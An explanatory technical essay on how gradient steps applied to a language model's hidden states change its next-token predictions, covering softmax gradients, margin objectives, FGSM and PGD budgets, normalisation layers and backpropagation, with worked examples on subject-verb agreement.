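# Changing a sequence model's predictions by moving its hidden state along a gradient

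## Hidden states, next-token probabilities and gradients

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Along the way, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. Anyone who can run the network themselves can stop it partway, change one of these vectors and let it finish. This changes the probabilities, even though the text and the network stay the same. Calculus gives the change to the vector that raises a chosen word's probability fastest. Researchers have used such changes both to find out how language models work and to control what they write.

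Suppose a model has processed the words "The key". English requires "is" rather than "are" after a singular subject, so a competent model gives "is" the higher probability. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain their method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They compute the direction in which moving one internal vector raises the probability of "are" relative to "is", move the vector some way in that direction, and let the model finish its calculation. If the step is large enough, "are" becomes more probable than "is", even though the subject is still "key" and the model has not been retrained.

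That example is only an illustration, but Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured very similar sentences in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They ran pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". On average, the log-probability of the correct verb exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable. Without the second noun, the gap was 6.49, a factor of about 660. They then replaced a single component of the 256-dimensional output of one of the model's 128 attention heads (parts of the model that copy information from one word to another) with the value from the other sentence of the pair. The average gap went from +3.48 to −1.50, making the wrong verb about 4.5 times as probable as the correct one. They copied the new value from another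 sentence instead of computing it from a gradient, so the experiment doesn't test the gradient method, but it does make plausible the method's premise that a very small part of the internal activity can determine which verb comes next.

### Tokens and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which contains 256,000 for Google's Gemma models. The network looks up a starting vector for each input token and transforms these vectors in a series of layers. The resulting numbers are called activations and vary with the text. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine these transformations, and they stay the same for every text. A hidden state, written $h$, is the vector of activations at one layer and one position in the text.

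The role of a hidden state depends on the type of network, and two types matter here. The older one is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time. At each word, it combines the new word with two vectors from the previous word, a hidden activation and a memory cell, and produces updated versions of both. Learned gates control how much of the old content is kept. When an LSTM reaches the verb of a long sentence, the only information it has about the subject is what those vectors have preserved. A change made to them at the subject therefore feeds into the calculation at every later word. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studies an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each.

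The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models, carries no single running state. It has a hidden state for each layer at each position. For the two tokens of "The key", the 16 layers of pythia-1b produce 32 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector that was there already:

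$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of its feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised a view of this sum in which the vector at each position is a shared channel, the residual stream, that every component reads from and adds to. The hidden state after a given layer is the content of the stream at that point. The final hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out in a formula.

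Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 5 stays in the sum through the final layer. It also changes the input to layers 6 and above, and so changes what they add. This indirect effect can be larger than the direct one.

The stream view also lets us follow a piece of information through the network. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found ten neurons at the position of the subject that strengthen the signal for its grammatical number. An attention head in the fourteenth of the sixteen layers carries the signal to the last position, where eight neurons in the final two layers convert it into a preference for one verb form. This is the main route, but they report that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. The place of an intervention therefore matters. Changing the hidden state at "key" after the fourteenth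 layer can have little effect on the verb, because most of the information has already reached the last position.

A transformer generates text one token at a time. Each attention head computes three kinds of vector from the hidden states: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to it. The head compares the query with all the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, point out that later predictions depend on the past only through this cache, which makes it the transformer's nearest equivalent to the vectors that an LSTM carries from step to step. Altering the cache affects every later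 token, whereas altering the hidden state after the last layer directly affects only the prediction at that position and leaves the cache unchanged. If that alteration leads to a different token being chosen, the new token still influences the rest of the text because it becomes part of the input.

### Logits and the output distribution

The hidden state at the last layer and the last position determines the next token. The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and multiplying the hidden state by it gives each token a raw score, its logit (some models also add a constant per token):

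$$z_v = w_v \cdot h$$

Most transformers rescale $h$ just before this multiplication, and the formula takes that as already done. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities of all the tokens together are the output distribution $p$.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, "is", "are" and "was", with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Raising the logit of "are" from 1 to 3 changes the probabilities to 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%. "Is" and "was" lose probability even though their logits stay the same, because softmax divides by a sum that includes all three tokens. Changing one probability always changes at least one other, since they must add up to 100%. The effect is wider in a real model, where moving $h$ changes nearly every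 logit at once.

Ratios are simpler. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum, so that

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{are}}}{p_{\text{is}}} = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$$

The right-hand side is the margin, which is the logit of the target token minus the logit of the token it should replace. The target becomes more probable than the other token when the margin rises above zero. The gap of 3.48 in pythia-1b is also a difference between two logits, and an intervention has to close it to make the wrong verb more probable than the correct one.

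### Gradients with respect to weights and to activations

The gradient of a quantity that depends on $h$, such as the probability of "are", is the vector of its derivatives with respect to each component of $h$. It points in the direction in which the quantity increases fastest. If a hidden state had just two components and the quantity were $3h_1 - 4h_2$, the gradient would be $(3, -4)$. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the quantity by 5. A step of the same length along $h_1$ alone raises it by 3, and a step at right angles to the gradient leaves it unchanged. The gradient is the same everywhere in this example, but for most quantities in a neural network it changes as $h$ moves. It is therefore reliable only for small steps, and moving farther requires recomputing it along the way.

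Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients in a network with millions or billions of weights. The network first runs forwards and stores its intermediate results. The algorithm then works back from the output through the layers, applying the chain rule and reusing the results from later layers. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward run, however many derivatives it computes.

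Training uses backpropagation to change the model's weights. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, backpropagation computes how the error depends on each weight, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the weights are fixed, and the model uses the same weights for every text it processes. To compute the derivatives for the weights, backpropagation also has to compute derivatives with respect to the hidden states, but training doesn't use them for anything else.

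The method in the opening example keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the hidden state by adding a small multiple of the gradient to it. In pythia-1b, this changes 2,048 numbers at one position instead of a billion weights. The change lasts only for the calculation that uses it, so the next prompt runs through the same model as before. Khorasani and colleagues contrast this with model editing, which rewrites weights so that a changed behaviour persists.

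Even with fixed weights, the results may not be natural, because training fitted the upper layers to hidden states that arise from actual text. Moving a hidden state along a gradient may produce one that no sentence would, so how the network processes it may not show how the network processes language.

### Testing and steering

One reason to alter hidden states is to learn what a model relies on. Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the hidden states, while leaving the model unchanged. Giulianelli and colleagues, who call probes "diagnostic classifiers", labelled hidden activations from their LSTM "singular" or "plural" according to the sentence's main verb, then trained probes to recover the label. Probes on the second layer averaged 90% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM later preferred the right verb, and 62% where it preferred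 the wrong one.

So the hidden state contains the information, in poorer form where the model fails, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of components, and a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in choosing the verb. To test whether the model uses the information, one can change the grammatical number that the hidden state encodes and see whether the predicted verb changes to match. Giulianelli and colleagues did this with a gradient computed from the probe's error. One can also compute the gradient from the model's own logits, as in the example of "The key", which requires no probe.

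*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) reports a clear effect from moving hidden states along probe directions, without a gradient step. Hao and Linzen worked with BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. They trained linear probes for grammatical number and used the probes' directions to move BERT's hidden states to the side for the opposite number. BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time before the intervention, and the incorrect form 84.6% of the time after they altered the hidden states at all positions in layer 8. Altering only the hidden state at the subject's position in that layer gave 42.5% incorrect verbs. In layer 12, the last, altering only the hidden state at the verb's position reduced accuracy to 7.6%. They caution that when an intervention has no effect,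 the model may still use the property in a form that the probes failed to find.

The other reason is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states while it runs. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used English sentences to find a direction for subject number in Gemma 2B, through a statistical analysis of one attention head's outputs. Adding this direction to the head's output switched the model's preference in Spanish sentences from singular verbs to plural ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the effect was weaker and fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects. A gradient can also provide a direction, even for targets much less clearly defined than grammatical number. Dathathri and colleagues, for example, used the gradient of a classifier to steer whole passages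 towards a topic or a sentiment.

Researchers followed gradients with the weights held fixed on images before they did so on text. They computed the gradient of a trained classifier's class score with respect to a picture's pixels, then adjusted the pixels until the classifier gave the wrong label. The result is called an adversarial example if the change is too slight for a person to notice, and a fooling example if the picture is unrecognisable but the classifier is still confident. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used the same step to generate pictures. Its update rule combines a term that pulls towards realistic images, a term that follows the classifier's gradient towards the chosen class, and a little random noise. Nguyen and colleagues note that the rule yields adversarial or fooling examples when only the classifier term is kept. Their better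 versions adjust a hidden code, from which a second network generates the picture, and backpropagate the classifier's gradient through that network to the code. The method is called "plug and play" because the classifier can be swapped without retraining the generator. Dathathri and colleagues adopted both the name and the approach for language models. They report that a model that follows only the classifier's gradient soon drifts into improbable text, the written equivalent of a fooling example.

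## What one gradient step at the last layer does to the output

A gradient step is easiest to analyse at the last layer, because only a matrix multiplication and a softmax lie between the hidden state and the output distribution. The effect of a step at an earlier layer also passes through the layers above it. From here on, $h$ is the hidden state at the last layer and the last position, after any final rescaling, so the logits are $z = Wh$.

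### The gradient of a log-probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula splits the log-probability of a token $y$ into two terms:

$$\log p_y = w_y \cdot h - A(h), \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}$$

The first term is linear in $h$, so its gradient is $w_y$. The second is the same for every token, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla A(h) = \frac{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}\, w_u}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}} = \sum_u p_u w_u = \bar w$$

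This is the average of all the rows of $W$, each weighted by the current probability of its token. Subtracting it from $w_y$ gives the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla \log p_y = w_y - \bar w$$

A step along the gradient moves $h$ towards the target's row and away from the average row. The average is weighted by probability, so the step mostly moves $h$ away from the rows of tokens the model currently favours. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula in a study of training. The gradient of the training loss, $-\log p_y$, at the last hidden state is a weighted sum of token rows. The target's row has the coefficient $p_y - 1$, and the coefficient of every other row is its token's probability.

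The gradients of $p_y$ and $\log p_y$ point in the same direction, because $\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y$ by the chain rule and $p_y$ is positive. They differ only in length. If the target's probability is one in a million, the gradient of $p_y$ is a million times shorter than the gradient of $\log p_y$, which is one practical reason to work with logarithms.

The length of the gradient depends on how wrong the model is about the target. Taking the target out of the average gives

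$$\nabla \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\,(w_y - \bar w_{\text{other}})$$

where $\bar w_{\text{other}}$ is the weighted average of all the other rows. The factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.99 when the target has a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 99%. The gradient is therefore long while the model gives the target little probability, and it vanishes as $p_y$ nears 1. Someone who repeatedly adds a fixed multiple of it takes smaller and smaller steps as the target wins.

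### Why related tokens move together

Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $h$ changes the logit of each token $v$ by exactly $w_v \cdot \delta$. For a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient, that is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, w_v \cdot (w_y - \bar w)$$

The changes in the logits of tokens $u$ and $v$ differ by $(w_u - w_v) \cdot \delta$, which cannot exceed the distance between rows $w_u$ and $w_v$ times the length of $\delta$. Tokens with nearly equal rows therefore get nearly equal changes, whatever the direction of the step. Katz and colleagues note that related tokens have more similar rows, so a step that raises "are" will probably raise "were" too.

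The probabilities respond less simply, because softmax is not linear. Its Jacobian is $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) writes out, and it gives the first-order change in the whole distribution:

$$\Delta p \approx \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) W\delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta p_v \approx p_v\,(w_v - \bar w)\cdot\delta$$

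To first order, a token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise. The change is scaled by the token's current probability $p_v$, so a very improbable token gains or loses little in absolute terms, even if its logit moves a lot.

There is also a limit for steps of any size. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the distribution can move at most half as far as the logits in any of the usual norms, so no token's probability can change by more than half of the largest change in any logit. For example, a step that moves every logit by less than 0.1 can't move any probability by more than five percentage points.

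The steepest way to raise $\log p_y$ by editing the logits directly is to raise the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lower every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. Changing $h$ usually can't produce this pattern, because $h$ has far fewer components than the vocabulary has tokens, so most patterns of logit change are impossible. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured how much of this pattern remains after it passes back through $W$. On 10,000 web documents and five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3), 95–99% of its norm was lost. The part that remained mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 with the original, where 1 would mean the same direction.

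Godey and Artzi studied the training signal lost this way, using the words that came next in the documents as targets. An intervention uses the same matrix to connect $h$ to the logits, so I expect a similar loss for a chosen target. The target can still gain a lot of probability, but only if the logits of many other tokens also change, including some that the ideal pattern would have left almost unchanged.

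Some tokens can't become the top prediction, whatever the step. If a token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be the highest.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has two components, $h = (2, 1)$, and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows are $(1, 0)$ for "is", $(0, 1)$ for "are" and $(-1, -1)$ for "the". The logits are 2, 1 and −3, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005.

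The average row is

$$\bar w = 0.727\,(1, 0) + 0.268\,(0, 1) + 0.005\,(-1, -1) \approx (0.723,\ 0.263)$$

and subtracting it from the row for "are" gives the gradient of $\log p_{\text{are}}$, which is $(-0.723,\ 0.737)$. Its length is 1.032. A step of length 1 in this direction is $\delta = (-0.700,\ 0.714)$, and it moves the hidden state to $(1.300,\ 1.714)$. The new probabilities are 0.396 for "is", 0.599 for "are" and 0.005 for "the", so "are" is now the most probable token.

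The logit of "is" fell by 0.700, the logit of "are" rose by 0.714 and the logit of "the" fell by 0.014. The probability of "the" still rose, from 0.0049 to 0.0053, because the logit of "is" fell much further. If the vocabulary also contained "were", with a row of $(0.1, 0.9)$, the same step would have raised its logit by 0.573, even though "were" was not the target.

The gradient promised more than the step delivered. A slope of 1.032 over a distance of 1 should raise $\log p_{\text{are}}$ from −1.318 to −0.286, which is a probability of 0.751 instead of 0.599. The reason is that $\log p_y$ is a concave function of $h$, meaning that its graph bends downwards and never rises above a tangent. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) proves the equivalent statement that minus the log-softmax is convex, and concavity in the logits carries over to $h$ because the logits are linear in $h$.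 One can see it directly by moving $h$ a distance $t$ along a fixed direction $\delta$ and differentiating twice:

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} \log p_y(h + t\delta) = -\operatorname{Var}_{u \sim p}\left(w_u \cdot \delta\right)$$

A variance is never negative, so the slope can only fall or stay the same. In the example, it falls from 1.032 at the start of the step to 0.564 at the end. Including the curvature at the starting point lowers the estimate from 0.751 to 0.618, which is much closer to the true value.

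This guarantee holds only for the logarithm. Extrapolating the probability itself along its tangent gives 0.544 for "are", which is too low. The probability is an S-shaped function of distance, so its tangent can lie above or below it.

### Log-probability, target logit or margin

To replace "is" with "are", a step could reasonably increase the log-probability of "are", its logit alone (with gradient $w_{\text{are}}$), or the margin between its logit and that of "is" (with gradient $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$). In the example, a step of length 1 along each gradient has the following effect.

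| Objective | Gradient | $p$("is") | $p$("are") | $p$("the") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | – | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Log-probability of "are" | (−0.723, 0.737) | 0.396 | 0.599 | 0.005 |
| Logit of "are" | (0, 1) | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| Margin of "are" over "is" | (−1, 1) | 0.396 | 0.599 | 0.005 |

Log-probability and margin give almost the same result because "is" and "are" hold 99.5% of the probability between them. If two tokens $\tau$ and $\sigma$ hold all of it, then $1 - p_\tau = p_\sigma$, and the two directions coincide exactly:

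$$w_\tau - (p_\tau w_\tau + p_\sigma w_\sigma) = p_\sigma\,(w_\tau - w_\sigma)$$

With two options, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their logits, as Gao and Pavel (2017) explain in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. An option's probability therefore rises only when its logit increases relative to the other's.

Increasing the target's logit alone did worse, and it can fail outright. Call the target $\tau$, the rival $\sigma$ and the difference between their rows $d = w_\tau - w_\sigma$. Khorasani and colleagues, whose full method uses the margin, prove that a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the margin by at most $\varepsilon \lVert d \rVert$. The proof is short. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's logit by $w_\tau \cdot \delta$ and the rival's by $w_\sigma \cdot \delta$, so it changes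 the margin by $d \cdot \delta$. Constants added to the logits cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$d \cdot \delta \le \lVert d \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \lVert d \rVert$$

and $\delta = \varepsilon d / \lVert d \rVert$ reaches the bound. Someone who raises only the target's logit moves along $w_\tau$ instead, and the margin then changes by

$$d \cdot \frac{\varepsilon w_\tau}{\lVert w_\tau \rVert} = \varepsilon \lVert d \rVert \cos\theta$$

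where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $w_\tau$. If that angle is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the step makes matters worse.

If the target's row is $(1, 0)$ and a rival's row is $(2, 1)$, a unit step along the target's row raises the target's logit by 1 and the rival's by 2, so the target falls further behind. The unit step that raises the margin most is $(-0.707, -0.707)$. It lowers the target's logit by 0.707 and the rival's by 2.121, so the margin rises by 1.414.

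This failure depends on an arbitrary choice of $W$. Gao and Pavel note that softmax gives the same probabilities if one adds the same constant to every logit. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ therefore changes no prediction. It also leaves the gradients of the log-probability and the margin unchanged, because the added vector cancels, but it does change $w_\tau$ and so the target-only step. In the example, adding $(-2, -1)$ to both rows turns the target's row into $(-1, -1)$ and the rival's into $(0, 0)$, and the target-only step becomes the best one for the margin. Getting different steps from models that make identical predictions for every hidden state seems to me a stronger reason to avoid the target-only objective than the existence of bad cases.

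Khorasani and colleagues also compared the two objectives on Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Wikipedia sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the grammatical number that a separately trained probe reads from the hidden state. It was 0.94 with the margin and 0.74 with the target's logit alone. Selectivity, which measures how little other properties changed, was 0.81 for both. These results come from one model and one set of sentences. The update also multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed step size, so the two objectives probably moved the hidden state by different distances, which may explain some of the gap in completeness.

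The margin ignores every token except the target and the rival. If a third token's row lies further along $d$ than the target's, its logit rises more than the target's, and it may become the most probable token. If it already holds most of the probability, the target can lose probability while its margin over the rival rises. The log-probability depends on all the tokens, so a small enough step along its gradient always makes the target more probable. However, this gradient shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1, whereas the margin's gradient is the same at every $h$.

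### How far to move, and by which measure

"The best step" means nothing until one says how large a step may be. To first order, a step changes an objective with gradient $g$ by $g \cdot \delta$, and the largest possible change depends on the norm budget $\varepsilon$ and on the norm that it limits. If it limits the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the margin proof applies again. The best step is the normalised gradient:

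$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{gain } \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$$

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this step under the name "Fast Gradient $L_2$".

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limited each component separately. They worked with images, where a tiny change to each pixel is invisible even if every pixel changes. Since $g \cdot \delta$ is a sum of terms $g_i \delta_i$, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full permitted size and the same sign as $g_i$:

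$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain } \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The paper used it to increase a classifier's error, but it can also increase a target's probability if the gradient is taken of that probability instead. The gain grows with the number of components, even though no component moves by more than $\varepsilon$. One of the paper's tests is very close to the last layer of a language model, because it used a shallow softmax classifier, in which a single matrix multiplication turns the pixels into logits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered handwritten digits.

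The two budgets are not interchangeable. In a hidden state with 2,048 components, a sign step that changes each one by 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 4.5. It changes components that barely affect the objective by as much as those that matter most. The sign step also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the hidden space and the rows of $W$ together leaves every logit unchanged, and the normalised gradient rotates with them, but the sign step generally does not. Pixels are natural axes for an image, but it's less clear that individual components are natural axes for a hidden state.

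Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the sign version, which for a hidden state reads

$$h^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(h^{(t)} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(g^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of each small step, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With a per-coordinate budget, the projection clips each component of the total change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With a Euclidean budget, it shrinks the total change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer, and the step usually uses the normalised gradient instead of the gradient's sign.

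*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that, on image classifiers, FGSM underestimated how much damage a perturbation within the budget can do. PGD searches more thoroughly, but it might stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. They found many separate maxima with very similar losses, and conjectured that no method relying only on gradients will do much better.

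Repeated gradient steps add little at the last layer. The margin is linear in $h$, so the first full step is already the best one. The log-probability is concave, so it has no inferior local maxima. In the example with "is" and "are", PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1 improves on the single step by less than 0.0001. Repeated steps are more useful at earlier layers, where the gradient can change direction between steps.

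Euclidean length is a poor measure of how much a step changes the predictions, though. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two hidden states should count as close if they produce similar distributions, and they measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small step, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$$

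where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W$, weighted by the current probabilities. If the budget limits this quantity instead of the length, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1} g$.

In the worked example, that direction is $(-0.447,\ 0.894)$. A unit step along it gives "are" a probability of 0.583, slightly less than the 0.599 from the ordinary gradient. But "is" remains 148 times as probable as "the", whereas the ordinary step cut that ratio to 75. The new direction takes probability from the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. A real model has far more tokens than hidden components, so it can't do this exactly.

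Park and colleagues built a steering method on this idea and tested it on Gemma-3-4B with probe directions. One prompt ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to switch the next verb to the third person. Simply adding the probe direction to the hidden state gave substantial probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. Their method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Because $\Sigma$ is nearly singular when a few tokens hold all the probability, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the calculation stable. They also found cases where ordinary steps preserve the unrelated probabilities fairly well, typically when nearly all the probability is already on pairs such as "maintain" and "maintains".

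### The final normalisation layer

The formulas so far apply to $h$ after its final rescaling. In most transformers, this rescaling is a normalisation layer, and adding $\delta$ before it has a different effect from adding it afterwards.

One common version is RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the components from each of them. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes LayerNorm as removing the part of the vector along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and then scaling the rest to a fixed length.

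In both versions, multiplying $h$ by a positive number $c$ has no effect on the output. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so this is very slightly inexact.) Any objective $f$ that one computes from the output therefore satisfies $f(ch) = f(h)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\nabla f(h) \cdot h = 0$$

so the gradient is at right angles to $h$. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) uses the same property for weights that feed into a normalisation layer. With LayerNorm, the gradient is also at right angles to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, since adding the same number to every component changes nothing either.

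For RMSNorm, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_h f = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \hat h \hat h^\top\right)(\gamma \odot g)$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of $h$, $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1, $\gamma$ holds the learned constants, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the normalised vector. The matrix in brackets removes the part that lies along $h$. The factor $1/r$ makes the gradient shorter when $h$ is longer, because the output depends only on the direction of $h$, and a long vector is harder to turn. A step of length 1 at right angles to $(2, 1)$ turns it by 24 degrees. The same step turns $(20, 10)$ by only 2.6 degrees. A norm budget is therefore easier to interpret as a fraction of the length of $h$ than as an absolute number. Goodfellow and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained image networks against perturbations of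 their hidden layers. Units with no upper limit on their activations simply grew until the perturbations were small by comparison, and rotating the hidden layers instead of adding to them solved that particular problem.

Normalisation also limits the margin a step can reach. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the normalised vector always lies on an ellipsoid, so its size is bounded. For RMSNorm and a hidden state with $D$ components, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the margin to $\sqrt{D}\, \lVert \gamma \odot d \rVert$, however large the perturbation. The gain of $\varepsilon \lVert d \rVert$ in the theorem of Khorasani and colleagues has no such limit, because they assume that the logits are linear in $h$. If $\delta$ is added before the normalisation, their theorem holds only to first order, with the projected gradient in place of $d$. As $\delta$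 grows much longer than $h$, their sum points in nearly the same direction as $\delta$, and the next-token distribution becomes nearly the same for every text.

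## How a step at an earlier layer reaches the output

At the last layer, the best direction for raising one token's logit relative to another's is the difference between their rows of $W$. At an earlier layer, the layers above transform a perturbation before it reaches the logits, so the same direction can have a different effect or none. Backpropagation finds the right direction by applying the chain rule to those layers.

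### Carrying the gradient back through the layers

Take a single position in a network with $L$ layers. The Jacobian $J_k$ holds the derivatives of layer $k$'s output $h^{(k)}$ with respect to its input $h^{(k-1)}$. Adding a small $\delta$ to $h^{(\ell)}$ changes the next hidden state by about $J_{\ell+1}\delta$, the one after it by about $J_{\ell+2}J_{\ell+1}\delta$, and so on up to the last layer. If $g$ is the gradient of the objective $f$ at the last layer, its gradient at layer $\ell$ is therefore

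$$\nabla_{h^{(\ell)}} f = J_{\ell+1}^\top \cdots J_{L-1}^\top J_L^\top\, g$$

The amount of computation depends on the order of multiplication. If we multiply from the right, each step multiplies a Jacobian by a vector to give another vector, called a vector-Jacobian product. For vectors with 2,048 components, this takes about 4 million multiplications, while multiplying two Jacobians together takes about 8.6 billion. In practice, the software doesn't build the Jacobians, because every operation in the network has its own rule for computing this product. The whole process takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and it also produces the gradients at all the layers in between.

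Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, its Jacobian is $J_k = I + M_k$, where $M_k$ is the Jacobian of the part the layer adds. With two layers left, a lower one (1) and an upper one (2), the gradient is

$$(I + M_1^\top)(I + M_2^\top)\, g = g + M_1^\top g + M_2^\top g + M_1^\top M_2^\top g$$

The term $g$ comes from the perturbation staying in the stream until the end. The other terms come from the perturbation's effects through the lower layer, the upper layer, and both in turn. Ten remaining layers would give 1,024 terms, and backpropagation computes their sum without computing each one separately.

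A small example shows why the direction has to suit the layer. Suppose "is" has the row $(1, 0)$ and "are" has the row $(0, 1)$, and the only remaining layer adds twice the second component of the hidden state to the first. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (-1,\ 1), \qquad J^\top g = (-1,\ -1)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin of "are" over "is" at the last layer. Below the remaining layer, a step of length 1 along $(-1, -1)$ raises the margin by 1.414. A step along $(-1, 1)$, the best direction at the last layer, changes both logits equally and leaves the margin where it was.

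### What the layer and the position decide

In a transformer, a step at an earlier layer changes more of the key-value cache. A step after layer $\ell$ changes the keys and values that layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ compute at that position, but not those of layers $1$ to $\ell$, which the model has already computed. In pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, a step after layer 5 changes the cached keys and values of eleven layers, and a step after layer 15 changes those of one. A step after layer 16 changes none, so it can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model outputs next.

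These models attend only to the current and earlier positions, so a perturbation at "key" can't reach the hidden states at "The". To change the verb after "The key to the cabinet", one can perturb the last position, or an earlier position whose information has not yet reached it. One backward pass gives the gradient at all these positions, which helps in choosing between them.

Methods that need whole Jacobians have to be more selective about positions. The Jacobian between two layers has about 419 million entries for ten tokens with 2,048 components each, compared with 4.2 million for one token.

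### Predicting the effect of a change without making it

The linear approximation predicts that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the objective by $\nabla f \cdot \delta$. Researchers use this prediction as a shortcut when studying which parts of a model matter, and their checks show how far one can trust it.

The slow method is activation patching, which runs a model on two related prompts, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measures the change in the output. The pythia-1b experiment that replaced one component of an attention head's output used this method. Each replacement needs its own forward run, and there can be very many activations to test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

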